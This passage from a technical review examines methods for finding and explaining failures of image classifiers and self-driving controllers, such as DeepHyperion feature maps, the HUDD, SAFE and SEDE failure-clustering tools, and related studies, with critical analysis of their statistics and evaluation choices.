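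In their main comparison, Mouret and Clune searched for small neural networks that recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better networks, than random sampling, a conventional evolutionary search, and an earlier method that also rewards variety. To make the comparison fair, they recorded every network the other methods evaluated and kept each method's best one for each cell. They described these results as preliminary.

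### Altering digits and roads

DeepHyperion searches over tests instead of robots and ranks them by closeness to failure instead of speed. In each cell, it keeps the test with the lowest fitness. If the digit classifier is 65 per cent confident that an image of a 5 is a 5 and 25 per cent confident that it is a 6, the fitness is the difference, 0.40. A new image in the same cell with confidences of 48 and 45 per cent has a fitness of 0.03, so it replaces the first. A misread image has a negative fitness, so it would replace either of them.

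The search begins with seeds, which are valid inputs that the program can alter. For the digits, Zohdinasab and colleagues took 900 images of a 5 from the MNIST test set. For the car, they generated 40 random roads, each defined by ten control points 25 metres apart. The program measures every seed and picks a varied starting group of 800 digits or 24 roads. It starts with one random seed and repeatedly adds the seed furthest from those already chosen, counting distance in steps along the two axes.

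DeepHyperion, like DeepJanus, alters a model of the input, because changing pixels at random would soon produce images that look like noise. For digits, a program called Potrace converts each image into Bézier curves, which are smooth curves with two fixed end points and control points that pull the line towards them. In an example from Zohdinasab and colleagues' slides, moving one control point 2.12 units to the left makes the curve bulge that way while both ends stay in place. The experiments allowed shifts of at most 0.6, so the example presumably uses a larger one to make the change visible. DeepHyperion then turns the curves back into an image. For roads, it moves a control point, draws a smooth curve called a Catmull-Rom spline through all the points, and builds the road along it.

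The program checks that each altered input is valid. A digit's control points must stay inside the image. A road must fit inside a square of fixed size, must not cross itself, and must not start and end at the same point. The new input must also differ from its parent. If any check fails, the program alters the parent again until the result is valid.

These checks don't guarantee that an altered 5 is still a 5, because small changes add up over many generations. Zohdinasab and colleagues observe that bold 5s are hard to recognise when part of the figure closes into a circle, because they can pass for a 6 or a 9. If people would also read such an image as a 6, the classifier has not made a mistake, and the cell is darker than it should be. The extended version of the paper limits how far an image may drift from its original seed to a Euclidean distance of 2. If brightness runs from 0 to 1,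 that is equivalent to changing four pixels from black to white. This limit makes the later digit maps more trustworthy than the first ones.

### From a feature value to a cell

To find a test's position on an axis, the program multiplies the feature value by a fixed number, α, and rounds down. If a feature is likely to range from 0 to 2 and the developer wants about 100 cells, α is 50, and a test with a value of 1.27 goes into cell 63. The developer sets α from a rough estimate of the range, which may be wrong, so the map grows as the search finds more extreme tests.

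Zohdinasab and colleagues illustrate this with two tests. The first lands at (2, 3), and the map consists of that one cell. The second lands at (5, 1), so the map expands to cover 2 to 5 on the first axis and 1 to 3 on the second. It then has 4 × 3 = 12 cells, two of them filled.

The program could instead enlarge the cells whenever a test produced a new extreme value, but tests that had been in separate cells would then compete for the same one. According to Zohdinasab and colleagues, this could make the search unstable, and the program would have to keep every test in memory to compare them again.

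When the search is over, a second formula redraws the map at the size the developer wants:

cell = number of cells × (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum), rounded down

One of the driving maps in the extended version has a lateral position axis from 145 to 199, divided into 25 cells that are each 2.16 wide. A road with a value of 160 goes into cell 6 (25 × 15 ÷ 54 = 6.94, rounded down). The minimum and maximum come from all the runs of all the tools compared, so the edges of a published map mark the most extreme tests those tools found, not the limits of what is possible. Including another tool could move every cell border.

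The program keeps only the worst test found in each cell, but it calculates the misbehaviour probability from every test it generated for that cell, including those it discarded. One search therefore produces two maps, one showing the worst test in each cell and the other showing the misbehaviour probability.

### The 2021 experiments

Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with DeepJanus and with DLFuzz, a tool that makes slight changes to pixels to activate more neurons. They ran each tool on the digit classifier 30 times, for an hour each time. On the simulated car, they ran only DeepHyperion and DeepJanus, 10 times each for ten hours per run, because DLFuzz can't change the shape of a road.

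DeepHyperion found failures in more cells than the other tools on every map. On the digit map for rotation and boldness, it had over 250 more failing cells than the next best tool. On the driving maps, it averaged between 10.5 and 53.4 failing cells. The highest average was on the map for lateral position and steering variation, where DeepJanus had about 5. DeepHyperion also filled more cells overall, averaging 111.8 on that map.

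The researchers also measured how far apart the failures were. They counted the steps along the axes from each failing cell to the failing cell furthest from it, then averaged these distances to get the spread. If the failing cells are (1, 1), (1, 2) and (5, 4), the distances are 7, 6 and 7, and the spread is 6.7. DeepHyperion had a significantly higher spread on every map except the one for lateral position and turn count.

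This measure can mislead because a tool with only two failing cells, in opposite corners of a 25-by-25 map, would get the highest possible score of 48. The problem arose in the extended study, where DeepJanus's final output had a higher spread than that of the improved DeepHyperion on two of the three driving maps. Zohdinasab and colleagues attributed this to the small number of failures DeepJanus reported.

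### Scoring a map-filling tool on its maps

All these measures count cells on a map, and DeepHyperion was the only tool in the comparison designed to fill a map. DeepJanus searches for the border of failure and isn't designed to reach cells far from it. Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore also counted failures regardless of where they fell on the map. The table gives the averages per run.

| Tool and axes | Digit failures | Driving failures |
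|---|---|---|
| DeepHyperion, discontinuity and boldness | 2,658 | – |
| DeepHyperion, rotation and boldness | 7,292 | – |
| DeepHyperion, rotation and discontinuity | 1,163 | – |
| DeepHyperion, turn count and steering variation | – | 140 |
| DeepHyperion, turn count and turn radius | – | 143 |
| DeepHyperion, lateral position and turn radius | – | 161 |
| DeepHyperion, lateral position and turn count | – | 213 |
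| DeepHyperion, lateral position and steering variation | – | 183 |
| DeepJanus | 43 | 5 |
| DLFuzz | 111 | not applicable |

The totals are a fair measure for DLFuzz, because it returns every failure it finds, but not for DeepJanus, which returns only its final archive of selected pairs and leaves out other failures. The totals also depend partly on the map. With the same classifier and one hour of running time, DeepHyperion found six times as many failures on one pair of axes as on another, probably because the axes determine which tests are kept as parents for new ones.

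In the extended version, Zohdinasab and colleagues counted the tests that DeepJanus had discarded, the same kind of comparison that Mouret and Clune had made in 2015. On digits, DeepHyperion still had significantly more failing cells. On driving, DeepJanus did about as well as the improved DeepHyperion on two of the three maps and was clearly behind only on the map of lateral position and turn count. Most of DeepHyperion's tenfold advantage in the 2021 driving experiments therefore probably came from how the researchers had counted.

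DeepHyperion still filled the most cells. This count is useful even though it favors DeepHyperion, because a developer can't call a combination safe unless someone has tested it. But neither study included a simple random generator, which is a significant omission because random sampling came second to MAP-Elites at filling cells in Mouret and Clune's experiment. The extended study added AsFault, which generates long roads for testing lane keeping. AsFault caused almost no failures, and the researchers suggest that it is better suited to higher speeds and longer roads.

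### DeepHyperion-CS: choosing better parents

The original program picks the next test to alter at random. This avoids favouring one region, but wastes time on tests whose altered copies never earn a place on the map. In the improved version, DeepHyperion-CS, Zohdinasab and colleagues gave each test a contribution score:

contribution score = number of copies that earned a place ÷ number of times the program picked the test

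A copy of a test enters the map if it fills an empty cell or replaces a test with worse fitness. Every test starts with a score of 1 so that the program will try it. If a test's first copy enters the map and its second doesn't, the test's score falls from 1 to 0.5.

The researchers describe this drop as halving the test's chance of selection, but the chance depends on the test's rank among all the tests on the map. The ranking also has only a modest effect, because the program uses it for half of its picks and chooses the rest at random. With the study's settings and the usual formula for this kind of ranking, the top test is about 1.7 times as likely to be picked as the bottom one.

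DeepHyperion-CS also changes how tests compete within a cell by giving every failure the same fitness, −0.1, regardless of severity. A more extreme failure therefore can't replace a milder one, and a test gets no credit for producing more failures in a cell that already has one. This directs the search towards cells without failures.

Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion-CS with the original DeepHyperion on six pairs of features. DeepHyperion-CS found significantly more failing cells on every pair except steering variation and curvature, and filled significantly more cells on four pairs. On the digit map for rotation and discontinuity, it found over 120 more failing cells than the original.

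The reported efficiency gain of "up to 65%" also comes from that map. It refers to the area under a graph of failing cells against time, which is larger when a tool finds more failures or finds them earlier. The gains were much smaller elsewhere, and on two of the three driving maps the two versions did not differ significantly in how efficiently they filled cells.

The driving results also need some caution because the researchers checked repeatedly for significance, which raises the chance of a false positive above the nominal 5 per cent. They ran each tool at least ten times, then stopped as soon as the difference between the versions was significant or they judged that they had enough data, up to a maximum of 20 runs.

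The most useful gain for a developer was on the digit maps. The original search had left large areas blank on the left side of both maps that used rotation. DeepHyperion-CS reached these areas and found many failures there, which showed that those combinations of features were possible. The two versions' driving maps had almost the same pattern, so a developer would have drawn the same conclusions from either.

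### The rule for a high-risk cell

A high-risk cell is one that meets both of the 2021 thresholds: a misbehaviour probability above 0.8 and a confidence interval whose lower end is above 0.65. Zohdinasab and colleagues use Wilson's interval, which is designed for proportions and works better than simpler formulas when there are few tests. If p is the share of tests that failed and n is the number of tests, the lower end is:

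(p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

At the 95 per cent level, z is 1.96. The table shows how the rule works out for a few cells.

| Failures | Misbehaviour probability | Lower end at 95% | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | no |
| 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.64 | no |
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | yes |
| 33 of 40 | 0.825 | 0.68 | yes |

Nine failures in 10 tests and 18 in 20 are the same proportion, but only the cell with 20 tests has enough evidence to pass. With about 40 tests or more, any cell above 0.8 also has an interval whose lower end is above 0.65, so the second condition makes no difference.

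The researchers don't state which confidence level they used. At 99 per cent, the lower end of the interval for 18 failures in 20 would be 0.62, and the cell would not qualify.

The maps also combine several runs. According to the extended version, Zohdinasab and colleagues calculate each cell's failure rate separately for each run and then average the rates, so a run with one test in a cell has as much influence as a run with 20. If the single test failed and ten of the 20 failed, the average would be 0.75, although only 11 of the 21 tests (0.52) failed. Wilson's formula is meant for a simple count of failures, so it isn't obvious how it should apply to such an average.

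### How the search affects the probability

More seriously, the tests in a cell are not a random sample. Suppose half of all roads with a certain curvature and turn count would make the car fail. Once the search finds one of them, it keeps that road as the cell's stored test, and every later test it derives from the cell is a slightly altered copy of that road. Many of the copies stay in the same cell, and most of them fail for the same reason as their parent. After 20 tests, 18 may have failed, so the cell looks high-risk even though the true failure rate for such roads is 50 per cent.

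The confidence interval can't correct for this because Wilson's formula assumes that the tests are independent, and 18 failures with a common ancestor may amount to little more than one discovery. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the interval shows, and the cells that pass the rule are less certain than the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.65 imply.

Even fair sampling within each cell would not give the car's failure rate in use, because a cell for hairpin bends takes up as much of the map as a cell for ordinary bends. To estimate that rate, a developer would need to weight each cell's failure rate by its share of real driving, which the maps don't record.

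The results of the two DeepHyperion versions fit this criticism. Both versions tested the same digit classifier, but the maps from DeepHyperion-CS had more high-probability cells. Part of the difference comes from areas that only DeepHyperion-CS reached. But its map for discontinuity and boldness also had slightly more dark cells and two more high-risk ones, even though both versions covered similar areas there. Since the classifier was the same, the search or chance must have caused this difference.

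Comparisons within one map are more reliable than the individual figures, though the same problem can affect them. If sharp bends have a failure rate of 0.9 and gentle ones 0.1 after a similar number of tests, the car very probably has more trouble with sharp bends. A developer who needs the actual rate for a cell has to generate new roads for it that aren't derived from known failures.

### Lateral position as an axis

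The high-risk regions on the 2021 maps with lateral position may appear because behavioural features generally describe the conditions of failure better, as Zohdinasab and colleagues suggested, or because lateral position is too close to the definition of failure.

A failure can change a test's position on the map. Suppose the centre of the lane is 200 centimetres from the margin, and a car stays at 190 for the first nine-tenths of the drive. If it stays there to the end, its average lateral position is 190. If it drifts out of the lane and averages 0 over the last tenth, its average for the whole drive is 171, which is about nine cells further left on the map described above. The map then groups it with cars that drove near the edge, even though it stayed close to the centre until it failed.

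In the extended version, Zohdinasab and colleagues note that drives with the same steering variation could pass or fail depending on lateral position. They present this as a finding about the car, but it would be expected if lateral position nearly measures whether a drive passes or fails.

Later maps support the view that lateral position works because of its closeness to failure, not because it is behavioural. If behavioural features were better in general, steering variation should also produce high-risk regions, which appear as dark cells. In the maps from the 2024 driving experiments, which Zohdinasab includes in the thesis, dark cells appeared for curvature with lateral position but not for turn count with steering variation. They also appeared for curvature with turn count, although both of those features are structural.

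The evidence for the region of high curvature is also somewhat stronger than the 2024 paper suggests. The paper defines dark cells by the 0.8 threshold alone, but Zohdinasab's thesis defines them by both thresholds, so the dark cells in this region apparently met the stricter definition.

It is less clear why turn count and turn radius had shown nothing in 2021. One possible reason is the change from radius to curvature, which spreads sharp bends over more cells. On the old axis, dangerous hairpins may have shared a cell with bends the car could handle, which would have lowered that cell's failure rate. But the researchers had also retrained the network on different roads, so it may have had different weaknesses.

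Lateral position can still be useful to a developer who wants to know how the car behaves before it fails. A car that drives close to the edge of its lane on gentle roads, but never leaves it, has a problem that wouldn't show up in a count of failures. But the developer can't use a map of lateral position to choose which roads to avoid or add to the training data, because nobody knows the car's position on a road until it has driven there.

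### Comparing the map with the training data

A developer can also put the training data on the same map and check whether the failures fall where training examples are missing. Zohdinasab and colleagues did this with DeepHyperion-CS. They counted only cells where the search found failures and the training data contained no failures, and split these into cells with training examples and cells without. The table shows the average number of each per run.

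| Axes | No training examples in the cell | Training examples, all handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Digits: discontinuity and boldness | 101.1 | 60.9 |
| Digits: rotation and boldness | 19.7 | 19.6 |
| Digits: rotation and discontinuity | 127.8 | 48.3 |
| Driving: lateral position and steering variation | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Driving: lateral position and turn count | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| Driving: steering variation and curvature | 12.1 | 0.0 |

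Nearly every cell on the last map had no training examples, because the researchers had trained this version of the network on only 20 roads and each road fills one cell. Every new failing cell was among those without examples, but this is weak evidence that missing training data caused the failures, since most failures would have fallen in such cells anyway.

The digit results are more informative because the classifier had far more training examples. On the map for rotation and boldness, half of the new failing cells already contained training images that the classifier read correctly, so having some examples of a combination was not enough to prevent failures. The classifier may have needed more examples, or the failures may depend on a property that neither axis measures, such as angular strokes, for which the assessors never found a working formula.

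## 2021 to 2026: Starting from the errors and describing them afterwards

A feature map can describe failures only in terms of the properties that someone chose as axes. Other researchers therefore start by collecting the inputs on which a network failed. They group similar cases and then look for what each group has in common. The main argument for this approach is that nobody has to guess the important conditions in advance.

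Starting from the errors is close to what safety engineers already do. They look through the images that a network got wrong, notice shared conditions such as a turned head or a shadow on the face, and estimate how often those conditions will occur during driving. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) treats each group of failures as a usage scenario, so that engineers can judge how likely it is, how it affects safety and what countermeasures are possible. Sorting the images by eye is slow, and engineers can easily miss a condition that affects only a few of several thousand images.

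### HUDD: grouping failures by what the network relied on

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) automated the sorting with a tool called HUDD, described in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. They worked with IEE, the company whose braking system Ben Abdessalem and colleagues had tested, and mostly studied networks that monitor the driver. These networks classify gaze direction, detect closed eyes, classify head pose or locate 27 landmarks on the face. The team also included two networks, trained on real photographs, that recognise traffic signs and eyeglasses.

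HUDD relies on the assumption that images a network misreads for the same reason produce similar heatmaps. It uses heatmaps of the network's inner layers, which give a relevance score to each neuron instead of each pixel. Inner layers tend to filter out irrelevant details such as the background. Layer-wise relevance propagation calculates the scores by starting from the network's output and distributing it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to each neuron's contribution.

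The distance between two images is the ordinary Euclidean distance between their heatmaps, after rescaling the scores in each layer. HUDD starts with every failing image in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the groups that fit together best. It stops at the point where allowing more groups would barely make them more uniform. It does this separately for every layer, then keeps the layer with the lowest value of this score:

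score = sum over all groups of (average distance within the group × the group's share of the images) ÷ number of groups

If one group holds 75 per cent of the images at an average distance of 4, and another holds 25 per cent at a distance of 8, the score is (0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8) ÷ 2 = 2.5. Distances calculated from more neurons tend to be larger, and the formula doesn't correct for layer size, so choosing a layer by this score may favour small layers as well as good groupings.

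For the gaze network, HUDD produced some groups of images in which the pupil was barely visible and others in which the gaze was close to the border between two directions. In another group, the driver was looking straight ahead. The network could not classify these images correctly because none of its eight possible answers was "straight ahead". Adding that as a ninth answer would fix the problem, whereas adding more training images would not.

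HUDD sorted the errors of five networks into 14 to 20 groups each, and the landmark network's into 71. An engineer who looks at five images per group would see 80 of the gaze network's 5,371 errors (1.5 per cent) and 23 per cent of the landmark network's.

### Do the groups have anything in common?

Four of the networks used simulated images, so Fahmy and colleagues could check the groups against the simulator's settings. If the images in a group share a head angle, for example, that angle should vary much less within the group than among all the errors. In nearly all the groups for three of the networks, and in 57 per cent of those for the closed-eye network, at least one setting varied less than half as much as it did among all the errors.

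This is a fairly weak test when there are many settings. The landmark network has 54, and its groups contain about 22 images on average, so one setting could easily vary less by chance. A 90 per cent reduction is much harder to explain by chance. For every network except the closed-eye one, 82 to 93 per cent of the groups reached that level, compared with only 29 per cent for the closed-eye network.

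The researchers also listed values that would plausibly cause errors, such as a head angle at which one eye is hidden. They called a group explanatory if a setting's average within it was close to one of these values and the setting varied less than half as much as usual. For head pose, 15 of 17 groups qualified. The faces in the other two showed white teeth, which no training image had. These two groups are perhaps the best argument for starting from the errors, because an expert choosing axes for a head-pose network would be unlikely to think of teeth.

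### SAFE: grouping failures by appearance

HUDD needs access to the inside of the network, and its grouping step took between 40 minutes and 14 hours. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) presents SAFE, which needs only the failing images. SAFE passes them through VGG16, a network already trained on everyday photographs, and takes 512 numbers from one of its last layers to describe each image. It then compresses these to 256 numbers and groups the images with the DBSCAN algorithm.

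DBSCAN groups images where many lie close together. It can keep a long or curved group whole, while methods based on distance from a centre tend to split it. It also leaves out images with too few neighbours. In one example with the head-pose network, an image needed about nine images nearby to form the core of a group, so a condition that caused only five errors could be missing from the results. This weakens one of the main arguments for grouping, that it brings rare conditions to the engineer's attention.

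The table compares the two tools on the simulated images. Most figures for SAFE are medians over ten trainings of each network. The last column shows how many of the plausible causes on the researchers' list had at least one matching group.

| Network | Groups (HUDD / SAFE) | Groups with a 90% reduction in one setting | Explanatory groups | Listed causes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 16 / 25 | 93% / 100% | 86% / 86% | 71% / 92% |
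| Closed eyes | 14 / 26 | 29% / 100% | 57% / 100% | 50% / 64% |
| Head pose | 17 / 24 | 82% / 90% | 88% / 90% | 60% / 80% |
| Facial landmarks | 71 / 64 | 85% / 90% | – | – |

SAFE did at least as well as HUDD on every measure shown. Part of its advantage probably comes from making more groups on three of the four networks, since smaller groups are more uniform and more groups can match more causes. On real photographs, however, SAFE sorted more than 800 errors of the eyeglasses network into only two groups, while HUDD made 14. Two groups probably don't describe that many errors well, but there were no simulator settings to check them against.

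Neither tool names the shared condition, so an engineer still has to work it out from the images, and may notice that the faces are turned left but miss that the light also comes from one side.

### What retraining on the groups achieved

The groups can also help choose new training images. An engineer collects a large pool of unlabelled images, and HUDD selects those closest to the known failures, so people need to label only these. The number selected depends on the size of the test set, the labelling budget and the error rate. For traffic signs, multiplying these gives 12,631 × 0.3 × 0.1835, or about 695 images, and HUDD selected 704.

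Fahmy and colleagues compared this with two methods that labelled the same number of images without using the groups. In the first, they retrained the network on a random selection of images. In the second, they retrained it on only the images in a random selection that it got wrong. The table shows test-set accuracy, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Network | Before | Better alternative | HUDD |
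|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.73% | 68.13% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% |

Most of the headline gain of 30 percentage points, for facial landmarks, came from adding new images. The pool for that network contained two new face models, and a random selection from it raised accuracy by 29 points. Using the groups to select images added 0.3 to 2.1 points across the six networks.

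Even these margins may be slightly too high. HUDD grouped errors from the test set, chose training images that resembled them, and was then scored on the same test set. The random selection did not use those errors. Testing on a separate set of images would have shown whether the improvement carried over to new cases.

### SEDE: turning photographs into value ranges, with the lamp among them

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues went on to describe the groups automatically in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (2022). Their tool, SEDE, starts from real photographs that a network misread and expresses what those photographs have in common as ranges of simulator settings, including lighting, which the early driving maps had kept fixed.

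Fahmy and colleagues trained three networks, two for head pose and one for facial landmarks, mainly on simulated faces. They fine-tuned the networks with real photographs and tested them on other real photographs. One simulator has 13 settings, three of them for the lamp's position. A more detailed one has 23, nine of them for the lamp's position, direction and colour. The remaining settings cover properties such as head angle, age, eye colour and freckles.

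SEDE first runs HUDD on the misread photographs, which produced 31 groups in this study. For each group, it then carries out three searches in the simulator:

1. It looks for 25 varied images that belong to the group. An image belongs if its heatmap is no further from that of the group's most central photograph than the heatmap of the group's outermost photograph is.
2. For each of these images, it looks for a similar one that also belongs to the group and that the network misreads.
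3. For each misread image, it looks for a similar one that the network reads correctly.

The searches are slow because the simulators take 20 or 100 seconds to draw one image. Searches averaged 80 hours with the simpler simulator and 400 hours with the detailed one, apparently for each group.

An algorithm called PART then learns rules that separate the misread images from those the network read correctly. In one example, the network fails if the head is turned more than 50.34 degrees to one side and is right if the angle is below 13.34 degrees. Between these angles, it fails if the head is also tilted by more than 60 degrees and turned by more than 30. PART can place these thresholds quite precisely because the search supplied a correctly read image close to each misread one.

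SEDE could not describe every group. The search found no matching images for four of the 31 groups, and no misread images for one other. Fahmy and colleagues suspect that the people in that last group were wearing jewellery, which the simulator can't draw.

To check the remaining 26 descriptions, the researchers generated 500 new images for each, with every setting chosen at random within the described range. On ordinary random images, the two head-pose networks were right 87 and 85 per cent of the time, and the landmark network 43 per cent. Accuracy was lower within all 26 described ranges, and significantly lower in 25. The lowest accuracies for the three networks were 6, 34 and 2 per cent.

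This is a fairer measurement than the misbehaviour probabilities on the 2021 maps, because the images are random samples from the region rather than altered copies of known failures. Many of the regions are only moderately dangerous. The network was right more often than wrong in 11 of the 26, and only five had a failure rate above 0.8, the threshold for a dark cell on a feature map.

The results do not show how much the lighting contributed. The study's introduction gives the example of a head turned by more than 60 degrees with light from an angle above 45 degrees, but this is an illustration, not a finding. The ranges don't show this either, because whenever PART leaves a setting out of its rules, SEDE adds the lowest and highest values among the misread images. Every description therefore includes a range for the lamp, even if moving the lamp would make no difference. To find out, an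 engineer would have to keep the head in the dangerous position and compare lamp positions inside and outside the range.

The earlier evaluations of HUDD and SAFE have a similar gap. The simulators recorded the light's strength or direction, but the list of plausible causes covered only the gaze, the eyes and the head. A group of images that caused errors because they were too dark would have counted against the tools.

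### Retraining with SEDE

For retraining, Fahmy and colleagues generated 50 images within each described region, which the simulator labels automatically. They compared the results with those from retraining on the same number of images chosen by HUDD or at random, measuring accuracy on real photographs.

| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial landmarks | 80.06% | 77.41% | 79.94% | 86.14% |
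| Head pose, simpler simulator | 51.65% | 44.33% | 45.80% | 56.15% |
| Head pose, detailed simulator | 51.03% | 55.57% | 60.65% | 69.68% |

SEDE's advantage of 6 to 10 points over the better alternative is much larger than HUDD's. It is also the best evidence that the described regions are relevant to the real photographs, since the researchers checked the regions themselves only with simulated images.

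The size of the gains is less certain. The 500 photographs used to test the head-pose networks all show the same person, so the gain of nearly 19 points may not hold for other faces. As with HUDD, the failures that guided the retraining came from the test set. The researchers retrained each network three times and kept the version that scored highest on that set, which raises all the retrained scores somewhat.

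### Groups of errors in everyday photographs

IEE's engineers had simulators that could reproduce most of what their cameras would see. In general image recognition, a photograph might contain almost anything, so researchers have tried other ways of finding the conditions that errors share.

In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2021) used features from a second network, trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input. These features tend to correspond to things people can see. A small decision tree then finds features whose presence or absence goes with a high error rate, and example images and heatmaps help people work out what each feature means. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues had used similar trees, but here a network supplies the variables.

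*3DB*, by Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), uses rendered scenes in which a developer places a three-dimensional model of an object and controls its pose, the background and the lighting. The method doesn't strictly start from errors, because the developer decides what to vary. But it works well for checking a suspicion that came from a group of errors, since the developer can change the lighting, for example, and keep everything else the same.

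Other tools look for error slices, which are groups of images with unusually low accuracy and something in common. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used a model that represents images and text in the same way, so a program can find the phrase closest to a group of images. In 1,235 test cases where the researchers already knew the correct slice, the tool identified it in 36 per cent, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35 per cent. Such a tool will therefore probably miss many weaknesses in an unfamiliar network.

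More recent tools use large language models to put the conditions into words. *LADDER*, by Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2025), retrieves sentences that match what distinguishes the images a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. A language model reads these sentences and proposes explanations, which the tool then tests on the images. This improves on a fixed list of attributes because the model can draw on general or medical knowledge. But a fluent description can sound more certain than the evidence justifies, so the test on the images matters more than the wording.

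### Dynasto: grouping collisions by what happened

A driving failure unfolds over several seconds, so a single image may not show what led to it. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) grouped collisions by the sequence of events before them. The two controllers they tested receive the cars' positions and speeds instead of camera images, so the study is about how to describe driving failures, not about vision.

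Each test puts the controller on a two-lane road with one other car. Humeniuk and colleagues trained the other car to cause collisions, then varied the starting positions and speeds to find more. They discarded collisions in which the other car had left too little room when it cut in or braked. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the required gap is only 10 metres, which is a minimum of 5 plus the 5 travelled during a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. A human driver would consider this dangerously close, so some of the collisions they kept may be weak evidence of how the controllers handle ordinary traffic.

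The program turns each remaining collision into a list of codes, one per time step. In the list 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999, the other car cuts in (6), brakes in front of the controller's car (7), and the two collide (999). The distance between two collisions is the number of codes the program would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one list into the other. The program then links each collision to its nearest neighbours and looks for groups of collisions with many links between them.

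This reduced about 200 failures per controller to about 12 groups. Humeniuk and colleagues watched recordings from the groups and found that the controllers changed lanes beside another car, merged with too little space, and failed to brake when the car ahead slowed down. These descriptions are much easier to act on than a list of 200 failures.

The method still depends on choices made in advance. Experts defined the eight types of event, and the program can't describe a failure in any other terms. The researchers also adjusted the grouping to match their own sorting of about 100 scenarios. The program may also be too sensitive to timing. If the cut-in in the example happened two steps earlier, the program would count two differences, although the story would be the same.

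### Memorised places and unfamiliar roads

Online mapping networks use a car's sensors to draw a map of lanes and road edges as it drives, and they are known to do much worse in areas that were not in their training data. Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026) started from this weakness in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning–Based Online Mapping* and tried to separate two explanations for it. On the public dataset nuScenes, the score of one network, MapTRv2, fell from 61 to between 25 and 29 when the training and test areas no longer overlapped. In the original split, 79 per cent of the test scenes were within five metres of a training scene.

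The network may have memorised what particular places look like, or it may have trouble with road layouts it hasn't seen. To tell these apart, Hubbertz and colleagues measured each test scene's distance from the nearest training scene and how much its road layout differs from the most similar training layout. Because they fixed both measures in advance, the study is closer to a feature map than to HUDD.

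The two properties are hard to separate because they are correlated (0.72), as nearby roads tend to look alike. The researchers therefore selected one set of scenes within five metres of the training data and another set further away, with almost the same mix of familiar and unfamiliar layouts in each. They measured reliance on memorised places as the increase in median error from the near set to the far set. To measure sensitivity to layout, they used only the far scenes and calculated how quickly the error grew as layouts became less familiar.

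The table shows both scores for four networks, using the original division of each dataset. Higher values are worse, and the two types of score are on different scales.

| Network | Places, nuScenes | Layout, nuScenes | Places, Argoverse 2 | Layout, Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 24.4% | 18.7% | 22.1% | 10.7% |
| MapTRv2 | 24.7% | 21.2% | 7.3% | 11.2% |
| MapQR | 57.1% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 10.7% |
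| MGMap | 33.2% | 24.1% | 22.1% | 10.7% |

All four networks have both weaknesses. MapTRv2's median error on nuScenes was 25 per cent higher away from the training locations when the layouts were equally familiar. Its error had risen by 67 to 110 per cent when the training and test areas no longer overlapped, so unfamiliar layouts probably account for a good part of that increase, although the training data also differed. The ranking on Argoverse 2 is less reliable because MapTR and MGMap have identical figures to two decimal places on both measures, which looks like a copying error.

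When Hubbertz and colleagues removed training scenes with nearly identical layouts, accuracy rose slightly for most splits of the data, even though the network had fewer examples. A better mix of roads would probably have helped more than additional recordings of the same kinds of road.

The matching step would also help with feature maps, because a dark region alone can't show which of two closely related axes matters.

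### The same failures on a grid and in groups

The head-pose network shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose that an engineer tests it on 1,000 images and it misreads 160. The numbers are invented, but the conditions are similar to those in the HUDD study. On a small feature map, the results look like this:

| | Head level | Head looking down |
|---|---|---|
| **Turned more than 50 degrees** | 120 of 200 failed (0.60) | no tests |
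| **Turned less** | 40 of 800 (0.05) | no tests |

The map shows that the network usually reads heads turned less than 50 degrees correctly, and that nobody has tested it on drivers looking down. Grouping the 160 errors would reveal neither fact, because the groups contain only images that the network was tested on and misread. A driver looking down at a phone could be the most dangerous case, but the groups would omit it until it had caused errors in a test.

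Grouping the errors might instead produce one group of 120 turned heads and another of 30 faces with visible teeth, with ten errors left over. The problem with teeth is hard to see on the map because the 30 errors are in a pale cell of 800 images. But the group alone doesn't show how serious the problem is. The failure rate for faces with visible teeth is 0.60, as high as for turned heads, if there are only 50 of them among the 800, but 0.06 if there are 500.

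An engineer can get both kinds of information by using the group to choose a new axis. If teeth were an axis and there were 50 such faces, the pale cell would split into one cell with a rate of 0.60 and another with a rate of about 0.01 (10 of 750). The new property must then be measurable in every image, including those the network read correctly. SEDE gets its measurements from the simulator's settings, so it could not describe the group that may have been wearing jewellery.

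## 2023: Whether people find the explanations useful

People given a feature map or a group of similar errors still have to work out why the network failed. In 2023 Zohdinasab and colleagues studied this step by showing people digits and film reviews that networks had misclassified. Each came with three possible explanations: its position on a feature map, a heatmap made with Integrated Gradients, and a heatmap made with LIME. The researchers also checked whether feature maps and heatmaps group the errors in the same way.

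### Two ways to make a heatmap

Integrated Gradients starts from a blank input, such as a black image, and changes it in small steps until it becomes the digit. The study used 50 steps. At each step, the program calculates every pixel's gradient, which is how much the network's output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The pixel's score on the heatmap is:

(brightness in the digit − brightness in the blank image) × average gradient over the steps

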